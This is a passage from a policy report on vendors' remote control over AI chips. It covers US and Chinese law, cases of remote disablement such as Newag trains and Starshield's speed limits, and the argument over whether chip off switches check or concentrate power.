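The two accounts may also refer to different things. Nvidia's engineers could have meant that they can tell roughly which country a cooperative customer's chip is in. The association could have meant that its members can't be sure of catching a smuggler who tries to defeat the check, or that smaller companies lack Nvidia's software. Either way, the options in the bill weaken the association's objection, because a vendor that can't locate its chips by signal delay might be able to use inspections, which are feasible and not new.

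The dispute affects how Commerce would write its rules, because the bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. Commerce might settle for occasional inspections if it accepted the association's view, but it could require location checks from the start if it accepted Foster's.

### Foster's plan for licences to operate GPUs

Foster plans to go further with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, Newsroom America reports. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. He suggested a similar requirement in 2025.

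Foster's plan would be a much bigger change than the Chip Security Act, which would let a chip that failed a location check keep working during an investigation. A chip without a licence presumably wouldn't work under Foster's plan, or would work only on its own. If the licences also expired, they would be operating licences like those researchers have proposed.

Foster hasn't published a text, so the most important details are missing:

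- Would the government issue the licences, or would Nvidia do so on its behalf?
- Would owners need to renew them, and how often?
- Would the rule cover chips in the United States, which the Chip Security Act leaves alone?
- Would it apply to existing chips, whose owners would first have to install new firmware?

The answer to the third question would matter a great deal to American owners. Export-only licences would give the US government power over foreign data centers, but licences that applied at home too would also let it decide which American companies could train a model.

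Foster would probably face more opposition than Huizenga has. Nvidia objects to kill switches in principle, and Huizenga's latest text is deliberately worded to avoid requiring them.

### What China can demand of Nvidia

China can set conditions for selling chips there, though it can't give orders to Nvidia's headquarters. Several Chinese laws deal directly with the powers a vendor keeps after a sale.

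China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, forbids suppliers of network products from installing malicious programs. Suppliers must also fix security flaws they discover, report them to users and the authorities, and provide security maintenance for the agreed period. The CAC cited this law, among others, when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. If Washington ordered Nvidia to stop updating chips in China, the company could break Chinese law by obeying.

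China's Cybersecurity Review Measures go further for critical infrastructure. Operators that submit a purchase for review must get their supplier to promise not to illegally control their equipment, and not to interrupt supplies or necessary technical support without a legitimate reason. The reviewers also consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade could cut off the supply. The supplier's promises cover most of what customers fear from a vendor, but it is unclear whether an American export ban would count as a legitimate reason to interrupt supplies or support.

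Chinese regulators have also used competition law to stop Nvidia from withholding products. In April 2020 they approved its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on several conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying GPUs and networking products to China on fair terms. In September 2025 they announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the antimonopoly law and those conditions. If the United States forbids Nvidia to ship a chip to China, Nvidia may be unable to satisfy both governments.

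China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids companies to carry out another country's discriminatory restrictions against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets the victims sue. If Nvidia disabled a Chinese company's GPUs on American orders, it would have a serious legal problem in China, where it has staff and customers.

Chinese law doesn't clearly entitle the government to Nvidia's signing key. It requires companies that operate networks to give technical support to the police and state-security agencies, but Nvidia mostly sells chips to those companies. Chinese regulators could still require access to source code, or even a separate key for China, as a condition of selling there, though American export law might forbid Nvidia to agree.

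China may learn about flaws in the chips more easily, because rules from 2021 require suppliers of network products to report a security vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Two days is often too short to write and test a fix, so the ministry could know how to attack a product before its owners could protect themselves. Reporting also lets the ministry warn the owners, which is the rule's official purpose.

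How much Nvidia would concede to China depends on how much it still hopes to sell there. China could threaten the large orders that Chinese companies have placed for Nvidia's RTX Pro cards. Threatening to ban chips that the US already bars Nvidia from selling there would give it little leverage.

### What China can demand of Huawei

A company in Malaysia that doesn't trust the American government might buy Huawei's Ascend accelerators instead of Nvidia's. Huawei writes the firmware and drivers for those chips, so the buyer would still depend on a foreign vendor and be exposed to a foreign government, in this case China's.

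China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". Intelligence agencies may ask organisations for the help they need. The law doesn't mention firmware, and no known case has tested whether an agency could use it to make Huawei sign an update that disabled or spied on a customer's chips.

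Huawei denies that the law could be used this way. In 2018 it sent American regulators a legal opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law doesn't let the government force equipment makers to install backdoors. The intelligence law also requires agencies to respect the lawful rights of organisations. Critics answer that these limits mean little if no court will enforce them against the security services. It is hard to imagine Huawei publicly refusing an order from China's Ministry of State Security, appealing, and remaining in business, as Apple could with an American order. The exact wording of the law therefore probably matters less in China than in the United States.

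China's Export Control Law of 2020 also lets Beijing restrict Huawei's exports of listed goods, technologies and services. Foreign users of controlled items must promise not to change how they use them without permission, and exporters that learn of a possible change must report it. If China listed AI accelerators, Huawei's customers could face rules much like those BIS applies to Nvidia's customers.

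American export rules may also restrict Huawei's foreign customers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate those rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology. A Malaysian company that chose Ascend to escape American control might therefore find American suppliers reluctant to deal with it.

For such a buyer, neither vendor is clearly safer. The United States has stronger independent courts but a long record of cutting off chip supplies. China has cut off fewer chip customers so far, but it would have less trouble getting Huawei to cooperate in secret. A buyer could split its orders between Nvidia and Huawei so that neither government could stop all of its chips, but it would have to maintain two sets of software and satisfy two sets of export rules.

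## How makers of other equipment have used remote control

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a vendor remotely disabling a customer's data-center AI accelerators. Nvidia's mining limiter slowed consumer cards, and when the company withdrew from Russia, it ended licences and sales but left the chips running. Evidence of how vendors use this kind of power therefore has to come from other equipment.

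Six cases are clear enough to compare, involving farm machines, trains, solar inverters, office software, chipmaking machines and satellite terminals. They aren't a representative sample, because people complain when a machine stops. Cases where a vendor could have stopped a machine but didn't would be missing, and so would slowdowns that no customer noticed.

### Farm machines stolen from Ukraine

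In early 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines, together worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported on 1 May that some had travelled more than 1,100 km to Chechnya. The thieves then found they couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

CNN relied on an unnamed local contact, and its report doesn't establish whether Deere or the dealer sent the command, or how long the lock took to work. The thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and they were reportedly looking for specialists who could bypass the lock. A bypass may have been possible, since in August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed that a person with physical access to a Deere tractor's display computer could take full control of it.

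Few people would object to this lock, since it protected the dealer that owned the machines. But most smuggled accelerators were bought rather than stolen, so a vendor that locked them would be acting against their owner.

Remote-control technology would also work less well on GPUs. A modern harvester has its own mobile connection, which works in an open field, while a GPU relies on its owner's network.

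### Polish trains that stopped at rival workshops

In 2022 a Polish repair company, SPS, overhauled several trains built by its competitor Newag. The trains then would not start, although SPS said it had followed the manual. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking team, to find out why.

The hackers extracted the software from the trains' computers and presented their findings publicly in December 2023. They reported code that would stop a train under certain conditions, which varied from one train to another:

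- The train had stood for about ten days at a rival's workshop, which the computer recognised by its GPS coordinates.
- Someone had replaced a particular component with one that had a different serial number.
- A certain date had passed.

They also found an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab that would release the lock. The train could lock without anyone sending it a command, so cutting its connections would not have prevented this.

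Newag denies installing the locks. It suggested that hackers had tampered with the software, and it sued both SPS and the Dragon Sector members. The evidence that the code existed is strong, because the team published technical details and found similar code in several operators' trains. Whoever wrote it, the code would have helped Newag win repair work, so a commercial motive is plausible.

Of the six cases, this one most resembles a hidden trigger in an accelerator's firmware. The firmware could in principle check whether a Shenzhen repair shop had replaced one of a GPU's components and, if so, stop the GPU from starting. Nobody has reported that Nvidia's chips do this. If they did, the owner's experts would have a harder job than Dragon Sector had, because Nvidia's firmware is closed, though an owner with 10,000 identical GPUs would have many to compare.

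### Solar inverters in the wrong country

An inverter turns the current from solar panels into the kind a house uses. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Their screens displayed a message that the device wasn't allowed in the owner's country and should be returned to the supplier.

Another company, Sol-Ark, had the right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States under its own brand, but the blocked machines had reached American buyers through other sellers. Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic authorisation check and said it hadn't approved these models for the American market. Requiring approval is reasonable for electrical equipment, but the check also protected the distribution agreement with Sol-Ark. Reuters returned to the incident in May 2025 but could not determine how many inverters had stopped.

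The owners had bought the machines openly and could do little except replace them or complain. A vendor could have the same reason to act against accelerators that reached a country through unofficial sellers. But households often connect an inverter to the manufacturer's cloud so that they can watch its output on a phone, then forget about the connection, whereas a data center's staff can see which machines contact the vendor and block the traffic.

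### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

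Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. That leaves open whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators closed the account. The American sanctions made it illegal to keep serving Khan, so the government didn't need to order anyone to disconnect him.

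In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would legally challenge any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise didn't reassure the International Criminal Court, which later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative.

A vendor may also withdraw more than the law requires. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required this, and sued in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services within days. A large vendor may prefer losing one customer for a week to risking a fine, even if the cutoff disrupts the customer's business.

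An email account is more like a licence for Nvidia's vGPU software than like an Nvidia chip. A cloud company could lose its vGPU licences because of sanctions, just as Khan lost his email account, but a laboratory that trains models on whole GPUs doesn't need those licences.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. Each can cost more than €200 million. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. American officials had raised the issue with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Bloomberg also reported that TSMC, which owns the machines, could disable them.

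Nobody has used this power, and neither company has explained how it works. The account relies on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence about the mechanism, but it is better evidence that governments take an interest once they learn a vendor might have an off switch.

TSMC's chip factories are much more like an AI data center than a farm or a house is. Its engineers are among the best in the world, and the factories guard their networks closely. Yet ASML reportedly has remote access to its machines there, presumably because they need constant maintenance and TSMC wants ASML's help. Expert staff and a closely guarded network don't protect an owner from the vendor if the owner leaves a connection open for service.

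TSMC also has a reason to accept the arrangement, because it would lock out an occupying army. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable anyway, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. An ordinary GPU buyer, by contrast, would be agreeing to a switch that would be used against the buyer.

### SpaceX's limits on Ukrainian drones

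SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, provides two satellite services that Ukraine's army depends on. Starlink is a commercial internet service, and Starshield is its military version. Ukraine receives Starshield through an agreement with the US government and uses it to fly reconnaissance drones and intercept Russian ones. A terminal for either service works only if SpaceX's network accepts its traffic.

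Musk had reportedly restricted service on his own judgment before. According to a Reuters investigation from July 2025, he ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022, and at least 100 terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In a letter to Musk, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) recalled that the military had bought Starshield partly to put communications under government control.

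On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose their satellite connection when they flew faster than 160 km/h, and in some cases at only 80 km/h (Ravid, 2026, *Ukraine's Starlink restrictions raise suspicions of Musk, Trump retaliation*). An adviser to President Zelensky said that the army had no warning and that several missions failed (Meduza, 2026, *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning*). The 80 km/h limit disappeared within a day. The 160 km/h limit lasted until 24 October, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*.

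Ukrainian soldiers tested the speed limit on satellite terminals by driving with them in cars, according to Ravid (2026) in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system still restricted in Ukraine*. The terminals stayed connected at 180 km/h in neighbouring EU countries, but cut out at 161 km/h once the soldiers crossed into Ukraine. Before October, the system had worked on drones flying at 400 km/h.

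These results look more like the effect of a setting than a fault. A fault would be unlikely to follow a national border, and 161 km/h is a round 100 miles per hour. A Ukrainian military source quoted by Meduza said ordinary Starlink terminals on drones stop working at about that speed, so Starshield may have lost its exemption from the commercial limit. That could have been a mistake, but one that should have taken less than 11 days to correct.

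### Who ordered the limits

The people in a position to know have given incompatible accounts of October:

- Musk wrote that the US military and "ultimately POTUS" decide any limits on Starshield.
- Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon."
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that nobody in the government had ordered a slowdown and that it "sort of happened".
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits alone under its terms of service.

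Anonymous sources also disagree about who ordered the restrictions. Those who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said Musk had, and that SpaceX then asked the White House to agree on a statement saying they had coordinated (*Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine's military Starlink service?*, Meduza, 2026). CBS News' sources also attributed the decision to Musk (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). But three officials told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. CNN's source said SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told lawmakers the same (*Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, Mollman, 2026).

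The Telegraph's version would reconcile much of this. Its sources said Musk proposed the slowdown to Trump, and one said Trump agreed. If so, Musk could believe he had permission, while Trump could say he had never given an order. A White House official called the story totally false.

Musk came closest to acknowledging a deliberate change on 24 October, when he wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes and added that "that loophole was closed last week". Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov replied that existing limits already prevented such use. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Musk's remark concerned the commercial service and that he maintains he restricted only Starlink.

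The same speed limit returned in November, along the front line and over Russian-occupied land. A Ukrainian official said that 10% of missions were affected on the first day, 50% on the second and 100% on the third (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). SpaceX replied, "There has been no change" (quoted in the headline of Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). The company told Ukrainian diplomats that the problem was technical.

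SpaceX's two statements could both be true if something failed without anyone changing the service. Either a spreading fault or a new setting applied in stages could explain the three-day pattern. Ukrainian officials suspect that Washington wanted to pressure Kyiv during negotiations with Russia, according to a Financial Times report cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*. On 2 December the limit over occupied land was still in place, and NATO couldn't tell who had set it.

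Even with skilled drone units, Ukraine couldn't repair the connection itself. It could fly its drones more slowly, but Russia's newest jet drones reach 600 km/h. Its main remedy was to complain publicly, and Zelensky credited public attention with restoring the service in October.

The American government had more leverage because it pays for Starshield, but Congress has struggled to get answers. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote that using the Starlink satellites "in no way" authorises SpaceX to change the service unilaterally. His staff had asked for a briefing several times and received no substantive response. He threatened to withhold support for funding other SpaceX systems, but Congress hasn't restricted any money so far. The senators asked SpaceX to preserve its network logs and configuration records, which could show who made a change and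 when.

A chip vendor has much less power over an accelerator than SpaceX has over a Starlink terminal. The terminal works only while connected to SpaceX's satellites, whereas an accelerator does its computation in the owner's building. A company that rents GPUs over the internet is in a position more like Ukraine's with Starlink, but the cloud company running the GPUs could cut it off more easily than Nvidia could.

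### Patterns across the cases

| Case | How fast it worked | Needed a connection? | What users could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines | Before the thieves tried to start them | Yes | Try to break the lock, or sell parts | One news report with an unnamed source |
| Polish trains | When a built-in condition was met | No | Hire experts to find the code | Published analysis, which Newag disputes |
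| Solar inverters | Unclear | Probably | Replace the inverter or complain | Owners' reports and Deye's explanation |
| Khan's email | Within about three months of the sanctions | Yes | Change provider | Microsoft confirms the disconnection, but not who made it |
| Chipmaking machines | Never used | Reportedly | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| Starshield | Overnight in October, over three days in November | Yes | Fly slower or protest | Field tests and conflicting official accounts; SpaceX denies a change in November |

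In the cases where equipment or a service stopped, it either depended on an outside connection or already contained the trigger. This supports the earlier conclusion that a vendor can't easily stop current accelerators once their owner has disconnected them from the network. But staying offline doesn't protect an owner from a trigger that is already built in, as with the trains.

The owners of the trains and inverters, like Ukraine's drone units, discovered the restriction when their equipment failed. An AI company might discover one the same way, and could easily mistake a few deliberate stoppages for ordinary faults. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, an owner of 10,000 GPUs would already see two or three GPU faults a day. The owner would notice if the whole fleet stopped at once, but might still spend days looking for a bug.

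Finding the cause doesn't necessarily identify who was responsible. Newag blames hackers, Microsoft's account is consistent with the court having closed Khan's email, and the American government hasn't agreed on who slowed a service it buys. If accelerators ever need operating licences, their owners will want every refusal logged in a record that the key holder can't alter. Otherwise a vendor could call a refusal a technical problem, and the owner couldn't check.

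Technical skill helped most when the user had the whole machine. SPS could take a train's computer apart and read its software, whereas Ukraine had the terminals but no access to SpaceX's network. Owners of accelerators are in a better position than Ukraine because they have the hardware and usually the experts too. They are in a worse position than SPS because the firmware is signed and mostly unreadable.

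Vendors can also lose business by using this power, or by appearing to. The International Criminal Court chose other software after one official lost his email. Members of Congress from Silicon Valley warned in a letter to the White House about Starshield that foreign customers would conclude that American technology is "at best, unreliable" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They noted that the European Commission and India already want to rely on it less. Vendors lose this business slowly, however, and Ukraine still uses Starshield because it has no equally good replacement.

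## Whether vendor control checks power or concentrates it

A remote lock kept thieves from using Ukrainian harvesters, while a speed limit on SpaceX's network made Ukrainian drone missions fail. The disagreement about vendor control over AI accelerators is partly about which case is the better precedent. Some see chips as a way to restrain whoever commands powerful AI. Others think the power to stop the chips would be more dangerous than most of the people it might restrain.

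Hardly anyone wants a vendor to hold this power alone. O'Gara and colleagues, like the designers of flexHEG, mostly want governments to make the rules and chips to enforce them. But vendors already have some control over the chips they have sold, and they would probably write part of the firmware in any future scheme, so both sides need to consider how vendors would behave.

### The argument for a check

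The case for vendor control as a check has four premises:

1. Whoever commands powerful AI needs many chips.
2. A vendor could stop or starve those chips in time to matter.
3. The vendor is independent of the people it would check.
4. The vendor would act on good grounds.

O'Gara and colleagues consider hardware a promising point of control because, unlike data and algorithms, it can't be copied. The computing power used in the largest training runs has more than quadrupled each year for a decade. Yet high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so controlling them would affect almost no other electronics.

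Running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it, and most AI chips do other work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million, or a quarter of the world's total. The total is therefore about 20 million, of which OpenAI uses 8% or 9%.

Even so, nobody could easily hide 1.7 million accelerators or buy them without the vendor noticing. The need for chips constrains anyone who wants to train new frontier models or run AI across a whole economy, but it constrains a small group with one stolen model much less. FlexHEG's designers accept that their system could govern only the AI that needs the most computing, because determined people will always find some chips outside it.

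The person who commands the AI may not own the chips it runs on. OpenAI, for example, mainly uses Nvidia chips but mostly rents its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A vendor would therefore often have to act through a cloud company. The cloud company could cut off a tenant faster on its own than with the vendor involved, and without interrupting service to its other customers.

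### Whether a vendor could act in time

Vendors today can do little to an owner beyond withholding support. An owner without support could probably keep most of its computing power for three years, and a seizure of power might take only days, so withholding support might not stop one in time.

Cutting off the supply of new chips does more harm to an owner who needs to keep growing. If the largest training runs keep quadrupling each year, a developer that matches the leaders now but gets no more chips would have a quarter of their computing power after one year and a sixteenth after two. This could prevent a temporary lead from becoming permanent, provided the vendor kept supplying the developer's rivals, but it would not stop a coup.

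The argument that vendor control could stop a coup depends on off switches in future chips. A licence that had to be renewed every day would let a vendor disable chips quickly enough for most emergencies. But no vendor has announced a chip with such a switch, and even if one had started work this year, most advanced AI would not run on these chips until the early 2030s. The switch would also have to resist tampering by the people it was meant to stop, who by then might have powerful AI to help them find its flaws.

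### Whom the vendor depends on

A vendor can check people's power only if it can refuse them, which is difficult when they are its largest customers, its home government or its own managers.

Google, for example, both designs accelerators and develops frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips, called TPUs. Google's managers are unlikely to use a switch against themselves, but they might be more willing to use it against a competitor. The investor Tunguz says Google first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* lists Anthropic, an AI competitor of Google's, among the outside customers for TPUs.

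O'Gara and colleagues prefer government oversight partly because public bodies are less exposed to commercial pressure. But if the government itself needs checking, the vendor would have to resist its own government.

### Nvidia's board in November 2026

The clearest recent evidence on Nvidia's independence from the US government concerns its choice of chief executive:

- In mid-November Jensen Huang resigned after press reports that raised national-security concerns. The board accepted unanimously. A committee of independent directors began investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him.
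- On 16 November President Trump said he "would not mind" if Huang returned.
- On 17 November the board's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him.
- On 22 November, after several days of increasingly open support for Huang, Trump urged the board to take him back. Administration officials spent that weekend planning his return and offered the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*.
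- On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Nvidia announced that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The announcement did not name the officials or describe their information. Semafor, citing one person, reported that Trump had phoned into a board meeting to argue for Huang (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). A White House spokesman said Trump was "totally involved". Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to the board.

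The directors had not finished their inquiry when the board voted, and Nvidia says they will complete it. The reports about foreign intelligence remain allegations. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump cited the attorney general's confirmation that officials knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law. In December a Justice Department official told Newsweek (Mollman and Feldman) that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

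The board may have had good reasons to change its mind. The government knows more than a company does about foreign intelligence, so consulting it was sensible. The directors also had a commercial reason, since Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned. But the president was publicly campaigning for a particular answer, and the board reversed itself in six days. Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) quotes Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins, who called it "crazy" to bow to pressure to bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation.

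The episode suggests that Nvidia would find it hard to refuse a president who cared about the outcome, especially since it needs export licences from his administration. But the episode didn't involve control over chips, and it doesn't show that Nvidia would sign whatever firmware the White House wanted.

Congress might give Nvidia some support if the company refused an unlawful order, but lawmakers now mainly want tighter control of it. House members questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren worried about Nvidia's influence over the government. She alleged that Huang had put profits before national security and asked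 why the government had let him.

Nvidia is also changing its internal oversight. It has created a committee of independent directors for national security and export controls, and on 23 November it said a new chief compliance officer would report to another board committee. A week later, Nvidia planned for the officer to report to Huang as well as the board, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That could make it harder for the officer to challenge Huang's decisions.

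### What would count as good grounds

Even an independent vendor could stop the wrong customer, because telemetry shows how hard a chip is working but not why. The classifiers Ansari cites only distinguish AI training from other work.

Suppose a much better detector recognised 95% of dangerous projects and wrongly flagged 5% of innocent ones. If one of a vendor's 1,000 largest customers were dangerous, the detector would probably flag that customer and about 50 innocent ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

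A vendor could investigate before acting on an alarm, and it would not need an alarm if a company's leaders openly defied the courts. But in an open conflict, the vendor's executives might have to decide who was in the right. After a disputed election, for example, each side could accuse the other of using AI to seize power.

Vendors would also have commercial reasons to use such a power. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies could use hardware controls to enforce their terms of service, for example against customers who link gaming GPUs to train AI. Commercial disputes are far more common than seizures of power, so a vendor with an off switch would have many more opportunities to use it for business than to protect freedom.

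### A smuggler, an AI company and a government

Vendors already have to deal with smugglers. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, after inspecting its data centers. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, recalled an impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having lied earlier when he said Nvidia had found no evidence of chips being diverted to China. Huang denied lying and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. Nvidia is still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it learned about from recent press reports.

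The grounds for acting against a smuggler are relatively clear, because export law restricts who may have the chips. Nvidia could refuse to sell Megaspeed more chips, but it has no known way to shut down the ones it has already delivered. It also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from chips that smugglers later divert.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if vendors could deactivate diverted chips, the United States might have less need to restrict sales to whole countries that smugglers operate through. An honest neocloud in Malaysia might prefer a chip that its vendor could deactivate to no chip at all.

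The second case is an AI company whose leaders seize power. Suppose they use its models to break into government computer systems, then ignore the courts. The police or a utility can cut off the electricity, and if the company rents its GPUs, the cloud company can close its accounts. With today's chips, the vendor would be slower than any of them.

The vendor could matter more if a company planning to seize power owned its data centers, guarded them and had its own generators. An off switch might then be the only quick way to stop the company without force, which is the best argument for having one. But the company could try to buy chips without a switch, and if it designed its own accelerators, as Google does, its leaders would control the switch themselves.

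If a foreign government used AI against its own citizens, the vendor's response would depend largely on the vendor's home government. Suppose a government used 20,000 Nvidia GPUs to track dissidents. Nvidia could refuse to supply replacements, and would have a strong reason to do so if the United States had imposed sanctions on that government, but much less reason if the two countries were allies. A refusal might also achieve little, because surveillance can require less computing than training frontier models. The designers of flexHEG think that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance.

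Vendor control is least likely to work against the vendor's home government. If the US government used AI against Americans, it could compel Nvidia's managers or seize the company's signing key. Huawei would be in the same position in China.

The US government might even be able to requisition the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the government takes direct control of developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defense, and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Read literally, the Act might let the government take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the government could do this without Congress or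 the courts is contested.

In that scenario, the law would require the vendor to supply the party that needed checking. Hastings-Woodhouse instead recommends safeguards inside the government's project, including a board given binding authority by Congress and plans for responding to an internal power grab.

An off switch could make matters worse, since the government could keep its own chips running and order Nvidia to shut down chips owned by a newspaper or an opposition party. Nvidia might refuse, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted software to unlock an iPhone. But Apple could rely on independent courts, and a government using AI against its citizens might not respect them.

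### The argument that it concentrates power

Nvidia calls a hardwired kill switch "an open invitation for disaster". Ansari considers remote disablement a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable. The concentration argument also has four premises:

1. Few companies design the chips.
2. A power to stop the chips would reach nearly every AI developer at once.
3. A state, a thief or an insider could take over that power.
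4. The people affected would have no vote and no appeal.

Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. This figure probably leaves out most of the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own use. Google has a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and much of that comes from its TPUs, so Nvidia's share of the chips in use is probably well under 90%. The market is still concentrated when these chips are included. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power.

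Competition could weaken this premise. AMD's data-center revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion in the quarter before 财联社's August report. About 150 companies are developing more than 200 AI chip designs, and OpenAI is designing one with Broadcom. Nvidia's profit margin of about 75% gives them all a good reason to compete. But according to the report, most will probably remain small, and even Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia products.

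A vendor could not stop nearly every developer at once with today's chips, because each owner would have to install the firmware that stopped them. That could change if future chips needed licences from a single key holder. Licences can name individual chips, so the key holder could also stop just one customer. That would limit accidental damage, but it would also make the power easier to abuse. Few governments would dare to stop all the world's AI, but one might quietly threaten a single company. Five companies hold 71% of AI computing power, so a few such threats could affect much of it.

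Whoever held an off switch would also be a target. Foreign intelligence agencies already have good reason to take an interest in Nvidia, and an off switch would give them another. The reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang are unproven, and nobody has alleged that it obtained a signing key. A vendor can protect itself against a lone thief or insider by requiring several employees to approve each use of a key. This would not help much against senior managers who could order all of those employees to approve, or against a government that could order the managers to do so.

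Nvidia's board is accountable to the shareholders who elect it, but a Malaysian hospital that relied on Nvidia's chips would have no vote. Even the shareholders' control may be weak. Nada Kakabadse, a governance specialist quoted by the Associated Press, thinks directors stop being independent after about eight years, and Nvidia's board includes people with longstanding ties to the company.

Supporters of vendor control could answer that the hospital has no vote on American export rules either, or on the decisions of an AI company that seizes power. The hospital could at least sue Nvidia or buy another vendor's chips. But its licence might expire that night, while a lawsuit could take years and new chips could take months to arrive.

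### Remedies

Shared keys would prevent one government, or one corrupt official, from using the switch alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges "significant potential for abuse" in a global scheme and treats approval by several major states as the most important protection. But requiring more signatures to keep chips running lets a smaller group shut them down by withholding theirs.

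Shared keys are also the only remedy that could use chips to check a vendor's home government. If American chips needed licences from three of five governments, the other members could refuse to renew those licences. The US government might never agree to share the keys for that reason. The scheme's designers think states would accept a comprehensive agreement only if they believed AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. A state that could make its own chips could still leave the agreement gradually by producing some without the switch.

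*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes a simple model of when states would stay. The agreement would be stable if:

- a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race;
- racing carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe;
- winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power.

If staying is worth 1, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, then leaving is worth roughly 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.01, almost the same as staying. A government that valued victory at three times the present balance would value leaving at about 2, so it would leave.

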